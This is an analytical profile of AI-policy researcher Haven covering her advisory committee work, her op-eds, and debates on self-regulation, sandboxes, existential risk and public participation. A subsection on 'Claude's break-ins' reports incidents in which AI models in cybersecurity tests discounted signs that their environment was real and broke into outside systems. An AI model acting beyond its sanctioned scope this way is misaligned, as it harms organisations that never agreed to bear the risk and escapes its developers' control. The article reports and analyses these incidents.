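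The safety document came from a different working group from the one Haven had led with O'Sullivan. According to her Data & Society biography, she "chaired" the Rights, Trust, and Safety working group. The committee called it Safety, Trust, and Rights, and in April 2024 Haven was one of its three chairs, with Montgomery of IBM and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford. The other members were O'Sullivan and people from Salesforce and Microsoft. Haven had to work out a common position with large technology companies in this group, whereas the four people in the Rights-Respecting AI group had already agreed.

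### What happened to the advice

By May 2024 the committee could cite considerable success. In its second-year report, NAIAC matched its advice to actions by the Biden administration, mostly in the executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order created chief AI officers in the agencies and a White House AI Council, called on several departments to use the AI RMF, and launched a pilot of the national research computing pool.

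The committee also credited the April 2023 statement by Haven and her three colleagues. It matched the statement to the order's language on civil rights and workers, and to a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memo required agencies to presume that certain uses of AI affected people's rights or safety, and to assess those uses before putting a system into service, much as the four had wanted.

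Such matches do not prove influence. The White House had written the Blueprint itself, so it had little need for the four to explain a rights-based approach. The committee recommended a US AI Safety Institute in December 2023 and later marked the recommendation as implemented, but NIST had already launched the institute in November. The committee and the administration often had similar ideas, and the committee's support probably helped slightly.

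The committee's list had no match for some proposals, including the investment in sociotechnical research, an observatory to measure progress in AI, and the extra money for civil rights enforcement. Some of these may have partly happened without the committee counting them. Congress passed no comprehensive privacy law during Haven's term.

Much of what the Biden administration had adopted did not last, and the rights language that Haven cared about most was the first to go. Administrative measures that either party could use lasted best. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He also revoked the 2023 order on racial equity from which the committee had taken its definition of algorithmic discrimination. In April, OMB replaced its memo with one that put more weight on rapid adoption but kept the chief AI officers and still required agencies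 to test and assess "high-impact" uses of AI. In June 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The committee tried to adapt to the new administration. MeriTalk reported that on 28 January 2025 it approved a draft report for the administration with ten areas for action. According to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), the committee hoped to open a dialogue with Trump's AI officials and put US competitiveness and innovation first among its overall priorities. It is unclear whether the administration used the report, how Haven voted, or whether the committee did any substantial work afterwards. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's publications, and its links lead to copies that a web archive saved the day after the inauguration.

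Haven's membership ended in 2025. Her three-year term was due to run out that spring, and Trump's Commerce Secretary would have had to approve a second one. The term most likely expired, as there is no sign that she resigned or was dismissed.

### Other advisory roles

Haven advised the members of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI but was not a member herself. She began advising it after it published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. Her biographies do not describe what she contributed.

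She also sits on a steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with researchers and campaigners. One Data & Society biography lists her on the policy steering committee, while another, which a University of Maryland event also used in 2026, lists her on the philanthropy steering committee. She may have moved from one to the other, but neither biography gives dates.

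Her other roles are more minor. In April 2022 she was on the board of Public Lab, a non-profit that helps communities investigate local pollution with cheap tools, and she was still on it when the committee's first report came out a year later. The 2022 announcement also lists her as a member of ACM's "US Tech Policy working group", presumably its US Technology Policy Committee. She has served on several NSF review committees, but the dates are not given. None of her biographies mentions a prize or other honour.

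## Her case on AI governance and the opposing views

Haven has made her public case on AI in interviews and short op-eds. She co-wrote each of her main op-eds, with Jenna Burrell in April 2023, Sorelle Friedler a few months later, Ami Fields-Meyer in October 2024 and Brian Chen in September 2025. The arguments in them are therefore shared, but they closely match what she has said when interviewed alone. She wants binding rules that start from the rights of the people AI affects, and she wants more people from outside the technology industry to help write them.

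### Whether companies can regulate themselves

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Haven and Burrell, who was Data & Society's director of research, replied on 3 April in the organization's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). They called the letter "a clever bit of rhetoric" and said its signatories had wrongly assumed that the industry should set its own benchmarks. They wanted the government to urgently pass a full range of regulations to protect people from harms that AI was already causing, rather than leave the industry to choose the values that would shape AI or to reassure the public about its own good intentions.

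This was only partly fair to the letter. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that it said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". According to Fortune (2023), it also asked for independent outside experts to audit the labs' safety protocols, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. But the labs would have helped write those protocols, and the pause was to be voluntary at first. No leading lab paused. That September the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), so by then both camps were asking for laws, though for different purposes.

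Haven explained her position to ACM in December 2023. She thought it "absolutely critical" that companies adopt responsible practices voluntarily, but said experience had shown this was not enough. Without enforcement, she argued, a company has a strong incentive to pass the risks of its products on to individuals and society. In her view, the government's job is to decide which harms it will not allow and to make it more expensive to cause them than to prevent them. It already does this for food, transport, housing and medicine, and she saw no reason to exempt technology companies.

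Suppose a fault in a bank's lending software costs wrongly rejected applicants $20 million, and fixing it would cost the bank $5 million. If the bank expects to lose only $1 million in business from the fault, it saves $4 million by leaving it alone. A $10 million fine would make the fix worthwhile only if the bank thought it had more than a 40% chance of paying it. Haven's argument therefore depends on regulators who can find violations as well as on laws that forbid them.

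A case from 2026 shows the problem with leaving such decisions to a company. *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026) describes Canadian court filings about a shooting in British Columbia that February. According to the filings, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's conversations, and its staff had recommended telling the police. Its leaders decided against it, and the company banned the user instead. OpenAI later said it was overhauling its procedure for such referrals.

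Haven told Bond that safety had to begin earlier, with the way chatbots interact with people. Developers design them to be "agreeable and validating", she said, which can be dangerous when a user is "spiraling or contemplating harmful actions". She wanted any safety policy to examine those design choices. OpenAI denied responsibility for a different shooting, at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT had given the suspect factual answers he could have found anywhere online. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of supplying information, but it does not address Haven's concern about validation.

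#### The sandbox bill

In September 2025 Haven and Chen, the institute's policy director, made a similar argument against the SANDBOX Act, a bill from Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would have the White House science office run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out AI products and apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules that obstructed them. In The Hill, Chen and Haven called this a "liability shield" (quoted in Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They expected companies to use it to keep discriminating, spreading deepfakes, worsening mental health risks and monitoring workers.

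Supporters of the bill argue that legislators cannot know in advance which rules will suit a new technology. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) defends sandboxes as a formal version of trial and error, which it calls America's usual way of governing inventions. It suggests that no technology would have become established if its makers had been required to prove it harmless first. Rules written for older products can also block new ones without protecting anyone. For example, a vehicle standard that assumes a human driver might require a driverless delivery van to have a steering wheel. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to find and change such rules. Cruz also said that the United States had to compete with China, and Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’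 to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) quotes his assurance that a sandbox "is not a free pass".

"Liability shield" is too strong if it means that injured people could no longer sue. *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reads the bill as preserving consumers' existing claims. The phrase is more accurate about regulators, who could not enforce a rule against a company exempt from it. This matters most for harms such as algorithmic discrimination, because victims often don't know they have grounds to sue. Lawfare warned that the exemptions could leave companies operating outside the rules permanently.

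There is little evidence on whether sandboxes work. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one about a decade ago, and many countries copied it. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed the research and found that sandboxes benefit the companies that take part, but found no evidence on whether they improve regulation or whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. Haven's opponents need evidence on both points. Some supporters of sandboxes also disliked the design of the one in the SANDBOX Act. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argued in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) that the main purpose of a sandbox is to teach regulators which rules to change, and that promoting growth is not enough.

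#### Voluntary audits and a call for law

By late 2026 a much larger trial of voluntary regulation was under way. AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments not backed by a licensing law. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

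The Accord supports the case for flexibility because it got rival companies to accept outside audits before Congress had passed any of the main bills on advanced AI. But it does not answer Haven's objection. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and a voluntary commitment does not by itself impose serious consequences for failure. The Accord will be easier to judge once an auditor has found a fault that would delay a profitable product.

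Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and government evaluators inside the labs, with power to block risky training. This supports Haven's argument for binding rules, which is striking because the rules would govern his own company. It gives less support to her view of what the rules should cover, because his proposals address the dangers of the most powerful models, whereas hers begin with discrimination, privacy and surveillance.

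### Present harms or existential risk

Haven objects that discussion of existential risk displaces other concerns about AI, though she does not deny the risk in her op-eds or the ACM interview. She told ACM that the focus on regulation, "particularly through the lens of existential risk", was making society miss a broader conversation about automation, its bias towards adopting AI, and the role of AI in its future. In their op-ed, Haven and Burrell said that "hype and catastrophizing" obscured the fact that a handful of private actors were in a position to decide the main directions of AI for everyone. The word "catastrophizing" suggests that she finds some of the warnings exaggerated, though she did not say which.

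Haven's starting point is clearest in her article with Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who had worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said the Senate was "starting from scratch" on AI. Haven and Friedler responded in The Hill with *The Senate doesn’t need to start from scratch on AI legislation*. They called Schumer's plan "heavy on fears about competition with China, light on rights-based protections".

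They pointed out that researchers had already shown that some AI systems do not work, and had found discrimination in education, finance and healthcare. They called required assessments for discrimination a clear first step, and said that liability and independent audits could help with systems that fail. Congress also had bills to build on, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would let the Department of Labor oversee surveillance at work. They also considered it useful to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which they called a "narrow but important" red line.

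This approach has the advantage of addressing measurable harms that lawyers know roughly how to remedy. Its weakness is that most of those remedies come after someone has been hurt. If a bank wrongly rejects someone, that person can appeal and receive compensation, but no one could reverse an extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Even a fairly small chance of such a large harm can justify acting before the evidence is good. The 2023 letter made a version of this argument when it warned of a race to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

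By 2026 some people inside the labs were describing the danger more bluntly. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) describes the resignation that September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI's builders sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the warning and estimated the risk at above 10%. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and technical experts disagree. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in a summary of recent press coverage that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, considers claims about extinction unsubstantiated and would rather use established methods of risk assessment.

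#### Whether policy can do both

Many people who worry about severe risks think there is no need to choose between addressing those risks and existing harms. Tech Policy Press' *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* shows that this idea had support on Haven's side too, since Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, would have backed a pause that also dealt with existing harms. Haven contributed to the advisory committee's 2024 advice to cover both kinds of risk. Outside testing, for instance, could check both whether a system is racially biased and whether it helps with cyberattacks, although the two tests need different specialists.

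Legislators have limited time and must decide what to make compulsory. One example is a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defended in 2026. Under the proposal, AI products would be independently verified, and the government and outside experts would decide how much risk is acceptable. Haven had objected to companies setting that level themselves, so she and the bill's supporters partly agree. But verification would be compulsory only for catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Companies could choose whether to take part for "everyday but serious risks", including chatbots that might push a teenager towards self-harm.

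Given her remarks to Bond about chatbots, Haven would presumably want this order reversed, or both kinds of verification made compulsory. The proposal is decent evidence that a focus on catastrophe can make present harms a lower priority. It is weaker evidence that this focus caused the larger defeats for rights-based policy in 2025, since the Trump administration's reversals would be hard to blame on people who fear extinction.

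A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, made another argument for early action in Fortune (2026), writing that a federal framework would give everyone legal clarity. Such a framework would cover civil rights only if its drafters chose to include them.

#### Claude's break-ins

The evidence for catastrophic risks has become more concrete since the advisory committee judged it largely speculative in 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.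 It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

These incidents strengthen the case for early action on severe risks, because a capable model acted in the real world beyond what its developer intended. But the incidents were still far from a permanent loss of human control, and the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them.

The break-ins also support Haven's side in two ways. First, human error connected the models to real systems, which fits her institute's sociotechnical approach. Anirudh Dinesh made a similar argument in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, attributing an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to a chain of poor human decisions where others saw a rogue AI. Second, the organisations that Claude broke into bore the risk of tests they had never agreed to, which is close to what Haven meant by companies passing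 risk on to the public. Better engineering practice would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have removed the models' willingness to ignore signs that the targets were real, so a sensible policy would address both engineering practice and the models' behaviour.

### Who decides

Haven told ACM that technical experts and the technology industry had too large a share in federal policy discussions. She called technical expertise and an understanding of competition "critical inputs", but wanted other disciplines and the affected groups to take part as well. In the article with Friedler, she wrote that experts outside the industry had worked on AI governance for years, some of them with public money, and that the Senate could ask them.

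More broadly, Haven told ACM that society is fixated on "what can we automate?" and fails to ask "what should we automate?" She borrowed from Meredith Broussard, who coined the term "technochauvinism" in her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence* for the belief that technology is always the solution. A school district considering software to mark essays might check whether its scores match those of teachers. To address Haven's question, the district would also ask whether pupils lose something when no teacher reads their work, and whether it should buy the software even if the scores are accurate. Parents and teachers can help answer these questions at least as well as the software's developers.

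Since then she has put more emphasis on political power. In October 2024, before Trump's re-election, she and Fields-Meyer published *AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism* in Foreign Policy. For Haven, the theme went back to her years in Budapest. In February 2026 Data & Society called for "democratic power over the institutions designing and deploying AI systems" in the essay that launched AI Civics. The essay was published on the institute's behalf, though Data & Society lists it on Haven's staff page. She also gave a talk on the subject with Ben Lee in 2026, at an event on libraries and AI in public life at the Obama Presidential Center, according to the University of Washington Information School.

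In 2023 Haven mostly sought to influence AI governance through Congress and federal agencies. The 2026 essay mentions an "absence of government regulation" and turns instead to collective bargaining and local decisions. This is a practical response to the loss of federal allies, but local bodies have little control over how a company trains its models.

#### The case for expertise and speed

Opponents have a good argument that regulating AI takes specialist knowledge. In May 2023, senators discussed creating a national AI regulator. Hodan Omaar replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023) that harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in other fields, so regulators need to know the industry they oversee. Haven partly agrees. She and Friedler also recommended laws for particular sectors, because these would build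 on what existing agencies do well.

The need for expertise is harder to avoid with the most advanced models. In July 2026, AI company employees wrote in a public letter that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Participants in a public meeting cannot design a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, but they can help decide how much risk is acceptable once someone has run the test. Haven's argument is strongest when it concerns that decision.

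The other objection is that consultation takes time. Cruz and his allies worry that slow rules will let China take the lead. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Daniel Castro warned in November against an alliance of progressives and populists who want to curb large technology companies and slow AI development. He preferred a coalition for faster adoption and tangible benefits. Delay does harm some people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnostic tool. Haven is closer to the progressives and populists on corporate power, but her op-eds are about who controls AI and for whose benefit, and she did not endorse the pause proposed in 2023.

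When ACM asked her whether regulation could keep up, Haven answered that the government already had the Blueprint and the NIST framework to work from, and that members of Congress from both parties seemed to regret failing to regulate social media. She was too optimistic about Congress, but events in 2026 showed that the executive branch can move quickly when it wants to. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its most advanced models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials examined what it could do. These interventions weaken the claim that governments are too slow to control AI, but they do little to advance Haven's idea of participation, since export controls normally involve no public consultation.

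The argument over state laws is also about which level of government should decide. Companies say that complying with fifty sets of rules is slow and expensive, especially for small firms that cannot afford many lawyers. Chen and Serena Oduro argued the opposite in a brief for the institute, *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, which appears in Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state regulation, according to Insurance Journal. The vote helps Haven's side because senators of both parties refused to take the decision away from governments closer to the public, but it does not settle whether state rules are better.

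Amodei's proposals of November 2026 also bear on Haven's worry about industry influence. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, in December 2026, that the technology adviser David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company may want rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Amodei may be sincere, and he knows far more than most legislators about training a large model. But when the head of a lab outlines the law that will govern it, someone without a stake in the company needs to check the outline, which supports Haven's case for outside experts.

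It is less clear how wider participation would work in practice. Haven pointed ACM to a 2023 policy brief by Michele Gilman, a legal scholar affiliated with the institute, on how to involve affected groups meaningfully. These groups will often disagree. Patients may want a diagnostic system that nurses distrust, and one town may welcome a data centre that its neighbour opposes. Haven has argued persuasively that these people should have a say, but has said much less about whose view should prevail.
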